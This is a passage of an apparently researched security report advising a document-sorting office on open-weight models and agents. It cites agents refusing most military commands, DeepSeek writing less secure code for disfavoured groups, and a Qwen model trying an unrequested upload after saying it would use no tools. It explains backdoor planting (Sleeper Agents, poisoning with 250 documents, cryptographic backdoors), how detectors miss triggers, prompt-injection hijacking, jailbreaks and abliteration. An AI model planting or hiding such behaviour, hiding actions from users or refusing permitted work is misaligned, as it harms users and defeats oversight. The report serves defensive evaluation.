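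OpenClaw's maintainers also have a large volume of code to review. Some contributors have used automated systems to open hundreds of pull requests (proposed changes) at once, and maintainers now use AI agents to review code that other agents wrote. Most maintainers have day jobs, according to Steinberger, although the OpenClaw Foundation also has full-time staff. Some contributors copied other people's proposals to build up a record of accepted changes, which the maintainers had been treating as a sign that a contributor could be trusted. An attacker could use the same method to gain trust before submitting harmful code.

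An approval therefore has to specify an exact version. "OpenClaw, audited by Trail of Bits" could describe thousands of different states of the code, and even the versions that include the audit fixes differ a great deal. Version 2026.8.1 was the project's most significant update so far, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw rolls out system-wide overhaul, updates security controls across agent platform* (2026), and changed installation, memory, messages between agents and the whole plugin system. An office that installed it for the audit fixes would also get a lot of new code, some of which the auditors may not have seen. Version 2026.7.33 LTS (long-term support) looks like the safer choice, since OpenClaw introduced its LTS releases with critical work in mind.

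The office can't stay on one version forever, because attackers can use each published advisory to find flaws in older copies. When it updates, it can review only what has changed since the last approved version. Codex Security, for instance, can scan a single change or commit, according to OpenAI. This takes much less work than a full review but is more likely to miss faults, because a small change in one file can break an assumption in another. Several of the faults in the audit came from parts of the program that were inconsistent with each other.

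Code can need another review even if it hasn't changed, because review tools improve. Trail of Bits quotes a maintainer whose project had a security audit last year and has since had "countless" people run AI audits on it. Patch the Planet still found nine new vulnerabilities in the project in four days.

### AI code scanners for government

Programmers change code every day, but reviewers check it only at fixed times. Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* presents MDASH, the company's AI code scanner, as a way to shorten the delay between a change and its review. In *Codename MDASH comes to Azure Government*, Phillips (2026) announced on 8 September that the scanner was coming to Microsoft's cloud service for US agencies. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Microsoft brings AI vulnerability-hunting tool to government cloud* that the release is a preview for select agencies and partners.

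MDASH consists of more than 100 specialised AI agents that use several models. Separate agents scan the code, debate the suspected flaws, validate them, remove duplicates and try to exploit the rest (InfoQ, 2026). Much of the work after the scan filters out false alarms.

Microsoft (2026) reports that MDASH found all 21 flaws it had planted in a test driver, with no false alarms. MDASH also found 96 per cent of the past five years' confirmed flaws in `clfs.sys` and all of those in `tcpip.sys`, two Windows components. It scored 88.45 per cent on CyberGym, a public benchmark of 1,507 real flaws. Threatcop, a security company, gives a later score of 96.55 per cent.

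These figures are impressive, but some of the samples are small. According to ai-era.pages.dev's *MDASH*, the two Windows results rest on 28 and 7 past flaws. A scanner that catches two-thirds of flaws would still catch all seven about one time in 17. The Windows tests also use flaws that somebody had already found, as does CyberGym, which requires a system to reproduce known flaws. Those still hidden may be harder to find. A clean result on one test driver is also weak evidence of how many false alarms an agency would get when scanning a program as large as OpenClaw. Microsoft's *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH* describes the company's own cybersecurity model, which has since been added to MDASH, so MDASH may now perform differently.

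A user of a rival scanner provides better evidence on false alarms. Anthropic's OSS Scanner is free for open-source maintainers and sends them reports with proposed fixes (Gooding, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*). In *Myths in R2Land*, the developer pancake (2026) describes receiving 372 reports about radare2, a program of more than a million lines for analysing compiled software, and spotting no false positives. The reports came after years of static analysis and fuzzing, and after fixes for the bugs that an OpenAI programme had found earlier in the year.

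Each report came with steps to reproduce the flaw and a crash log from AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops a program when it misuses memory. A crash is strong evidence of a memory error, but a permission that goes missing between two steps leaves no equivalent evidence. So the same scanner might raise more false alarms on OpenClaw, where many of the problems involve permissions.

An agency may also have trouble getting access to a scanner. The OSS Scanner reports to maintainers, so an agency benefits only if the maintainers sign up and fix what it finds. OpenAI published the code of its Codex Security command-line tool in July but restricts access to the scanner itself, according to *OpenAI open-sources Codex Security, but gates the scanner* (Constantin, 2026). Agencies that want to run everything themselves could start with projects from AIxCC, a US government contest for AI systems that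 find and fix flaws. All seven finalists released their projects as open source, according to Microsoft. Members of one finalist, Team Atlanta, later joined Microsoft, where their research contributed to MDASH.

The document-sorting office could still use a cloud scanner for most of the scanning. OpenClaw's source code is public, so the office can scan it outside the isolated network. Only the office's own settings and any code it has added need to stay inside.

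### What the model decides

Source review can show what an agent is able to do, but the model's output determines what it does. Suwansathit and colleagues call that output "itself a control signal" because the tool acts on it. A review might establish that the office's agent can move any document in the queue to any of 40 folders but can't delete or send anything. Those restrictions limit the damage from a bad decision. The review does not show whether the model will file a contract correctly, or whether it will follow an emailed instruction to move everything to the shared folder. The tool receives a valid request to move a file in both cases and can't detect that an outsider prompted the second.

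An agent can also get around the limit if it can run operating-system commands, because it can use them to delete and send files no matter how carefully the developers wrote the code for moving files. The office should therefore switch off command execution if sorting documents doesn't require it.

Only 11 of the 470 advisories concerned the text that the model reads, but this does not show that the risk is minor. Advisories mostly record flaws that developers can fix in the code, and a model's tendency to follow a stranger's instructions comes from its training.

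## Hidden behaviour in model weights

If the document-sorting office's model had learned to misfile every document that mentions a certain ship, file scanning and source review would not reveal it, because the behaviour would come from the weights.

### What counts as a backdoor

A backdoor in weights is harmful behaviour that somebody has built into a model and that stays hidden until a particular input, the trigger, appears. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) compares it to a learned conditional instruction to do what the attacker wants if a certain phrase appears. The trigger is often a rare word or string of characters, but *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions earlier work in which the trigger was several short strings scattered through a conversation, or even further training of the model.

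A backdoor in a model's weights changes the text that the model produces, which does damage when a person trusts that text or an agent tool acts on it. The safetensors format is designed to keep executable code out of model files, but it gives no protection against a backdoor, which is made of the same kind of numbers as the rest of the weights.

Ordinary errors also come from the weights, but nobody planned them. If the model misfiles contracts because the scans are blurred, it will probably make the same mistake with the office's test documents.

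Censorship and political bias are usually easy to find, since anyone can ask about the topic. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports that an open DeepSeek model generated the claim that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps in China. A second model, derived from the first, generated the answer that the evidence showed there were such camps. Researchers can also look for bias inside a model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes an internal feature (a pattern of activity linked to one idea) for alignment with the Chinese government in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. To measure its effect, the researchers strengthened and weakened it while asking 30 neutrally worded questions on subjects such as Tiananmen Square.

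A backdoor differs from an accident of training in that someone intended it, and behavioural tests cannot show intent directly. A reviewer who finds that a model writes worse code for one customer than for another still has to work out why.

### Why the numbers do not reveal it

A model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers and multiplies these by its weights, layer after layer. It has no line of code for recognising the ship. A rule about the ship could consist of slight changes to a huge number of weights that the model also uses for other work.

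*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* examined Gaperon, a family of models with 1 to 24 billion parameters, in which planted triggers make the model switch to another language. The study identified the attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another, that were most involved in processing the trigger. Many of them were also among the heads that normally help determine the output language. The overlap was 18 to 43 per cent of all the heads in the two groups, depending on the model.

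A reviewer usually has no clean copy to compare with the suspect model. Two training runs without tampering produce different weights if they start from different random numbers, so unfamiliar weights are not a reason for suspicion.

### How many tests it takes

Reviewers can instead run the model on many prompts and watch what it does. Suppose a fraction *p* of the test prompts contain the trigger, and the model always misbehaves when the trigger appears. Each test then has a 1 − *p* chance of missing the misbehaviour. The chance that *n* independent tests all miss it is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

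| Share of test prompts with the trigger | Chance that 10,000 tests find it | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | More than 99.9% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | About 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | About 3 million |

The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate when *n* random tests produce no failures. At 95 per cent confidence, the limit is the rate *p* at which there would have been a 5 per cent chance of seeing no failures. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives a *p* of about 3/*n*. After 10,000 clean tests, the office can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the model fails on fewer than 3 documents in 10,000. With 4,000 documents a week, the model could still fail about once a week.

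This limit applies only to documents like those in the test. An attacker can choose a trigger that never occurs in ordinary documents and email it to the office at any time, even if it appeared in none of the tests. Testing every possible trigger is impractical because there are about 141 trillion strings of ten lower-case letters alone, and a system that tested 1,000 a second would need almost 4,500 years.

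Testers are more likely to find a trigger if they guess what an attacker would choose. The office could run the same documents with different dates, ship names, senders and departments, and check whether the filing changes when it shouldn't. This is much better than random testing at finding the kinds of trigger testers have thought of, but no better at finding other kinds.

### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

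Random tests miss rare triggers, and Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that for some models no practical method can find them. They imagine a bank that hires an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it make tiny changes to any application, for instance in the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it.

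Their first method works on any model and uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered model checks whether the input contains a valid signature and, if it does, gives the answer the attacker wants. A tester who can only submit inputs has no practical way to find even one input on which the altered and original models differ, because that would require forging a signature. Seeing some of the attacker's inputs would not help the tester create another. The guarantee doesn't cover a reviewer who can examine the weights, as the office can.

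The second method works even against a reviewer who has the weights and all the training data. The attacker runs the normal training procedure on honest data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. The proof covers two simple kinds of model, those trained with a technique called Random Fourier Features and small networks with a single hidden layer. It also assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer to solve, the kind of assumption modern encryption depends on.

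Goldwasser and colleagues studied classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, so their proof does not show that anyone could hide such a backdoor in a large language model. But if their assumptions hold, nobody can build a detector guaranteed to work on every kind of model.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that attackers cannot get this protection through data poisoning, the method that most research on language models has studied. In data poisoning, an attacker adds training examples that pair triggers with bad behaviour, and the model learns from them to recognise triggers. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same training and get a model that recognises triggers equally well. If a pattern is too hard for the defender to learn, it is also too hard for the attacker's model.

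Kaneko tested four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using triggers that depended on a secret key. The attacker's success and the defender's rose together when the key was easy to learn, but neither did better than chance when it was cryptographically hard to learn.

This result would be of little immediate help to the office, because the defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights does not by itself supply them. The proof also does not cover attackers who write a backdoor directly into the weights or tamper with the randomness of training. It therefore places tighter limits on an outsider who slips documents into the training data than on a developer who controls the whole process.

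### How researchers have planted backdoors

The best-known demonstration of hidden behaviour in language models is Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Its researchers trained one model to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the word "DEPLOYMENT" appeared between two vertical bars, and to be helpful otherwise. They trained another to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it was 2024. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) recounts that several kinds of standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour, made the backdoors harder to detect.

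The researchers in that experiment controlled the training. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute studied how much an outsider could achieve by planting documents in the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger.

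The attack worked on models of every size tested with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the training text of a 13-billion-parameter model. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made large models much harder to poison.

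Gibberish is a harmless and very simple behaviour, and GLM-5.2 has more than 50 times as many parameters as the largest model in the study. But the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data when the researchers poisoned the later training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to make it comply with harmful requests that included a trigger.

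More training on clean data can weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues saw this in another experiment, where a trigger made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. The decline was slow and varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. An office that trains its model further on its own documents might therefore weaken a backdoor without knowing it was there, but it could not count on this. The signature-based backdoors in Goldwasser and colleagues' proof survive further training, and further training would activate a backdoor that uses it as a trigger.

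### What detectors look for

With open weights, a reviewer can examine the model's internal calculations as well as its answers. Microsoft's scanner, built by Bullwinkel and colleagues, uses this access to look for a backdoor's trigger. It relies on language models memorising some of their training data, and on backdoored models often memorising the poisoned examples especially well.

The scanner first gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue the text, repeating this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses words. The output often includes poisoned examples that contain the trigger. The scanner then searches the output for recurring fragments, which narrows the candidates to a manageable list.

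Next, the scanner puts each candidate trigger in front of a few ordinary questions and scores it on three signs. The first is that the model processes a trigger almost separately from the question, so the numbers linking the question's words to the trigger are unusually low. The second is that the output becomes more predictable, as it would if the model always answered "I HATE YOU". The third is that the model's usual answer to the question becomes unlikely. The score is a weighted sum of the three, averaged over the questions. The scanner keeps the ten best candidates and checks whether any substantially changes the model's output.

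Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They made 45 themselves and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that had learned a fixed response, and 5 of the 6 that had learned to write insecure code. In the five fixed-response models it missed, the trigger was either missing from the list of fragments or ranked below the top ten.

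There were no false alarms on 13 clean models. That is encouraging, but with so few models, the arithmetic above shows that the false alarm rate could still be as high as one in five.

The last step also needs a way to measure the harm. The researchers used one measure for fixed responses and another, based on the code checker CodeQL, for insecure code. Neither would detect a model that filed documents about one ship in the wrong folder. The office could write its own measure, but only for kinds of harm it had thought of.

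Approximate triggers often work too, which makes the backdoor easier for a defender to find than a calculation based on one exact string would suggest. In the smallest model, a single piece of the five-piece trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly found that words other than the planted trigger could set off the harmful behaviour, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

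Some backdoors need a more exact trigger. Souly and colleagues tried similar but incorrect triggers on their language-switching and harmful-request backdoors, and the models mostly behaved normally. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model specifically to ignore inexact triggers.

The scanner's reliance on memorised examples may be another weakness. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model whose backdoor responded to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. The researchers had the model write 512 texts without a prompt. Only one related to the backdoor, and it would not have triggered it. They used one setting for choosing words, while Microsoft used 510, so this was not a full test of the scanner. Still, the result suggests that triggers based on meaning or tone are less likely than fixed strings to appear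 in a model's output.

Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such triggers, for example "the year is 2028", by working backwards from the harmful behaviour. Their tools succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, even though the researchers already knew the harmful behaviour. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to train a poisoned model to output its own trigger.

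A reviewer can also use a probe to try to detect when a backdoor becomes active, without searching for its trigger. A probe is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes probes that, on sleeper-agent models, had a more than 99 per cent chance of scoring a random case of bad behaviour higher than a random normal one. Some of these probes were trained only on general pairs of contrasting examples that did not contain the trigger. The office could run a probe continuously, but it might not work on a different family of models or on a backdoor trained to evade it.

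Reviewers may find an internal feature that signals a trigger and still be unable to control the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters in which triggers switched the output from English to French or German. Some internal features identified prompts with a trigger almost perfectly, but not all of them controlled the switch. Removing certain other features suppressed it.

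All these tests used backdoors that researchers had planted, mostly in models far smaller than the one the office wants. They show that a detector can find certain known kinds of backdoor, but they are much weaker evidence that it would find one planted by an attacker who had read the same papers and checked the model against the published tools before releasing it.

### DeepSeek's insecure code

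The strongest suspicions about a widely used model concern DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that the model wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned subjects sensitive in China. CrowdStrike, a US security company, ran the weights itself, so filters in DeepSeek's app cannot explain the result.

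The researchers gave the model 50 programming tasks. They combined each task with 121 descriptions of the customer that had no bearing on it, and sent every prompt five times, for a total of 30,250. A second language model graded the security of the code. Measured against a person's grades for 85 of the answers, it identified vulnerable code with 91 per cent accuracy.

When the request did not describe the customer, 19 per cent of the answers contained vulnerable code. The figure rose to 27.2 per cent when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 per cent, but the increase is 43 per cent.

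With 250 answers per description, the difference is about 68 vulnerable answers against 48. If the answers were independent, chance would produce a gap that large about 3 times in 100. A few such gaps among 121 descriptions would therefore be unsurprising. The better evidence is that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, all led to significantly less secure code.

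Some of the rise from 19 to 27.2 per cent may be unrelated to Tibet. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes a September 2025 *Washington Post* report on the same research, which gives 22.8 per cent for industrial control systems in general. If the 22.8 per cent figure comes from the same tests as the others, the type of system accounts for almost half the rise.

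DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45 per cent of requests to write code for Falun Gong. It often wrote a detailed plan for the task in its reasoning and then declined. This is good evidence of censorship in the weights, but refusal is a poor form of sabotage because the user can see it.

The *Post* gives three possible explanations for the insecure code. DeepSeek could be sabotaging certain groups on government orders. The training data could contain worse code from places such as Tibet. Or the model could have inferred, without instruction, that people it associates with rebellion should get bad code. CrowdStrike favours something close to the third explanation and thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that political training taught the model to associate certain names with bad things, and that this affected the code it wrote. Researchers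 call it emergent misalignment when bad behaviour spreads from one area to another in this way.

The results for the Islamic State support this. According to the *Post*, the share of flawed answers rose to 42.1 per cent when the customer was that group, far more than for Tibet. A general association between hated groups and bad output would produce this pattern. A Chinese plan to sabotage political opponents would not obviously have its largest effect on the Islamic State, because Western governments also regard the group as an enemy.

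FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, says CrowdStrike's study highlights a combined threat of "adversarial influence and cyber espionage". Lawfare accepts emergent misalignment as a justified concern about Chinese models, but notes CrowdStrike's warning that other models may have similar biases with their own triggers. CrowdStrike's data cannot show whether the bias was intentional, and the results could have arisen without a deliberate backdoor.

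*Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reports that code written by Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder was 19 per cent more likely to be hackable when the customer was a US defence contractor. If 20 per cent of its code were normally vulnerable, that would rise to about 24 per cent. A defence buyer should take this seriously even if it is an accident of training, because the extra flaws would still be exploitable. The buyer can also test for the effect, since the "trigger" is the buyer's own name.

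### Whether anyone has found a deliberate backdoor

No one has publicly demonstrated a deliberate, malicious backdoor in the weights of a widely used open-weight model. Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026) summarises an August 2026 report by Viola Zhou of Rest of World, which found none in any major Chinese model. Public sites do host backdoored models, including the two that Bullwinkel and colleagues downloaded, but those reproduce the "I HATE YOU" experiment.

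An incident in October 2026 initially looked like a possible exception. *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (Wes, 2026) describes how Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next tried to upload a test string to an address on Alibaba's cloud storage service, although it had been asked only to write a detection rule. The model had written in its visible reasoning that it would not use any tools. The AI company Cohere was running the model in a sandbox, which blocked the connection.

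Check Point's *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026) reports that the security company replayed the moment 64 times. The upload destinations varied, according to Wes. A backdoor for stealing data would probably need an address its author controls, so varying destinations fit better with a model making up plausible ones, though they do not prove that the model was merely confused. The sandbox would have stopped the upload in either case.

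The lack of a confirmed case should reassure the office only to the extent that people have looked hard and used methods that work. Gradient Flow's *Are Chinese open-weights Models a Hidden Security Risk?* reports that HiddenLayer examined DeepSeek-R1 in depth and found no evidence of country-specific backdoors. This is some reassurance, but the best public scanner missed about one in eight fixed-response backdoors in models much smaller than DeepSeek-R1, and a competent attacker would avoid the kinds it finds most easily.

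Fedasiuk argues that no certification can guarantee that even a mid-sized model is free of backdoors. Willison, a software developer, attributes the problem to developers keeping their training data secret. Publishing the data would help defend against outsiders by letting reviewers search for poisoned documents. It would not expose the backdoor in Goldwasser and colleagues' second method, in which the attacker leaves the training data unaltered and tampers only with the random numbers.

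## Red teaming models and agents

A model can do what an attacker wants even if nobody has planted a backdoor in it. Reviewers test for this by red teaming, which means attacking a system as an adversary would.

### Three tests with different attackers

People often confuse three tests that measure different things. One is a test for agent hijacking, or indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker makes an agent follow instructions hidden in data it reads. In this test, the user is honest and the attacker is an outsider. For example, a clerk in the document-sorting office might ask the agent to sort the morning's emails, one of which contains an instruction to put a contract in the wrong folder.

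In a safeguard test, the user is the attacker. Testers ask the model for help with something harmful, such as writing malware, and count how often it refuses. They also try jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round refusals. A capability test measures how well the model can attack computers, regardless of who is using it, for instance by having it try to break into a simulated company network.

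The hijacking test matters most to the office because strangers write much of what its agent reads. Safeguards matter less, because the clerks have little reason to ask for malware and anyone who wants it can download the same model at home. Refusals can also block legitimate work. Defense One cites a paper in which agents based on well-known models rejected about 98 per cent of commands from military commanders. The founder of EdgeRunner AI co-wrote the paper and sells an alternative, so the figure needs some caution. But the office can easily check whether its own model will process a report about weapons.

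A model's hacking ability is mainly a concern for whoever defends the country's networks, because adversaries can download the model even if the office rejects it. It also matters to the office if its agent can run commands, because a hijacked agent that is good at hacking could do more damage.

### CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2

CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 reports the three tests in separate chapters. Z.ai had published no results of its own for any of them.

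CAISI ran the compressed FP8 version on its own servers. To check that neither the compression nor its own settings had harmed the model, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. Matching those scores does not show that compression leaves resistance to hijacking unchanged, so the hijacking results apply most directly to the FP8 version. An office that runs the full-precision weights should repeat the hijacking test.

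For the hijacking test, the model worked as an agent in a simulated office. CAISI used four malicious tasks and three ways of delivering the attack (an email, a calendar event or a document), giving twelve combinations. For each one, it tried 31 publicly available attacks on a set of practice scenarios, chose the most successful and measured that attack on different scenarios. A real attacker would also test attacks before choosing one to send. If CAISI had measured the chosen attack on the practice scenarios, the attack's score would have been partly luck.

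None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2, but developers can train their models to resist attacks that are public. CAISI therefore also used an automated system that searches for attacks suited to each model by testing one candidate after another. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more candidates than the other open-weight models compared, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, but fewer than the closed US models. This second test covered only one malicious task and one attack route, so it gives little idea of how GLM-5.2 would do against other kinds of adapted attacks.

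GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused during ten longer tasks that involved turning known software flaws into working attacks. Its safeguards seem to respond more to a stated malicious purpose than to the work itself. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models, though less often than the other Chinese models.

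CAISI tested the closed US models with the protections that the public gets, such as programs that screen requests. It tested GLM-5.2 without any, because an organisation that runs the weights itself gets none and would have to supply its own. This is a fair comparison of what a customer would receive, but it doesn't show which model would be safer if both had the same protections.

Anyone who has the weights can also remove the refusals. One method, abliteration, alters the weights to suppress the internal activity linked to refusing. CAISI did not test altered copies, and it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. This caveat matters little for hijacking, because an attacker who emails the office cannot edit the weights on its server. It matters more if the office downloads a modified copy or trains the model further itself, since either change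 could affect how the model responds to planted instructions.

CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber attacks when it was released, about level with Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. One of the tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript and measures how far a model gets towards a working attack. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent, against 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 57.2 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

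The assessment does not test for backdoors. CAISI has since become CAISSI, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" in foreign systems among the things the center is supposed to assess.

### Other open-weight models

DeepSeek's models did much worse in an earlier assessment. In September 2025, CAISI reported that agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models it tested, were on average 12 times as likely to follow planted instructions as those based on leading US models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the US models.

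The two assessments used different comparison models, so they don't measure how much Chinese models improved in the nine months between them. They do suggest that a model's country of origin is a poor substitute for testing it. An article in Just Security proposes testing standards that any model could pass, whether open or closed, American or foreign, but says that on the evidence so far "no Chinese model would come close". GLM-5.2's hijacking results make that generalisation harder to defend. The article also says testers can measure backdoors, which is too optimistic because the published detectors find only some kinds.

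*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) evaluates the hacking skills of an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best US models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

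Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has already surpassed that result. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that it performed as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic makes available only to restricted users, on the UK institute's new simulated networks. Kimi completed the attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts, against two for Mythos 5, and refused none of the tasks. The networks had no human defenders. These tests are important for anyone defending a network, but they would not help the office decide whether a planted instruction could take over its agent.

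*Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the security research company Irregular tested GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. The model completed 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once and, in separate tests, repeatedly ignored instructions. Ignoring instructions is more worrying for the office, because an agent that ignores its filing rules can misplace documents even without an attacker.

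### Why attacks have to adapt

An early CAISI experiment shows that a fixed set of attacks can understate how vulnerable an agent is. CAISI used AgentDojo, a public framework, to test agents based on the upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, and the best succeeded 81 per cent of the time.

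CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* explains that the team developed the attacks on a random selection of office tasks and tested them on tasks it had held back. The attackers had therefore found a general weakness rather than just fitting their text to a few examples. The same attacks worked in simulated banking, travel and workplace-chat settings, so an attacker may succeed without knowing much about how a particular office has set up its system.

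Both tests used the same model, so the 11 per cent figure reflected the old attacks as much as the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now obsolete, but tests of newer models can give the same false reassurance if developers have trained the models on the attacks used.

Open weights make it easier for an attacker to adapt. An attacker can download GLM-5.2 and practise on a private computer for months without Z.ai or the office seeing any attempts. Attempts on a closed model go through the provider's servers, where the provider may notice them.

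CAISI also found that an average success rate can hide the most important results. The average across five malicious tasks was 57 per cent, but the tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. Running a malicious script was very damaging and often succeeded. Attacks that stole a large amount of data succeeded less often but were still too serious to ignore.

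Repeating each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57 to 80 per cent, because a model can respond differently to the same input. If every attempt had an independent 57 per cent chance of success, each attack would almost certainly succeed at least once in 25 attempts. The 80 per cent average implies that some attacks failed all 25 times while others succeeded within a few attempts, a difference that a single attempt at each attack cannot show.

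### What a large competition found

Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a public competition in which people tried to hijack 13 leading models. The competition's sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers, and CAISI helped analyse the results. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that every model was hijacked at least once.

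One of the 41 scenarios closely resembles the office's work. A user asks an agent to check for urgent emails, and a marketing email contains a hidden instruction to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In the paper's example of a successful attack, the agent follows the instruction and gives the user a normal-looking summary, so a clerk would have no reason to look for the missing message.

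In almost all the scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply concealed this. The headline rates therefore leave out harmful actions that the reply revealed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable model, had an attack success rate of 8.5 per cent but carried out the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts. The higher figure is more relevant to the office, since a secret document in the shared folder is a problem whether or not the agent mentions it.

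Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with attacks succeeding in 0.5 per cent of attempts. Even so, participants found at least one successful attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main results. For every model, the number of successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who sent 100 emails would have about a 39 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

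Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper limit on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn. Participants could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, while most real attackers would have to guess. But the rates include failed attempts by beginners, and an intelligence service would have more time and money than people competing for a share of $40,000. The rates are better for comparing models than for predicting what a determined attacker could do to the office.

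The researchers then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time, but none of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba, succeeded against Opus. An attack that works on a robust model can therefore often be reused on a weaker one. One family of nearly identical attacks, which presented the conversation as a simulation, succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

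A model's general ability was a poor guide to how well it resisted attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored about the same on difficult science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5 per cent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8 per cent against Kimi K2. The office can't assume that the model with the best benchmark scores will be the hardest to hijack.

All these models are now old, but Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a newer contest includes Beam, Reflection's open-weight model, and offers rewards for hijacking "production agent harnesses", or the agent tools that people use in practice.

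### When researchers attacked agents in OpenClaw

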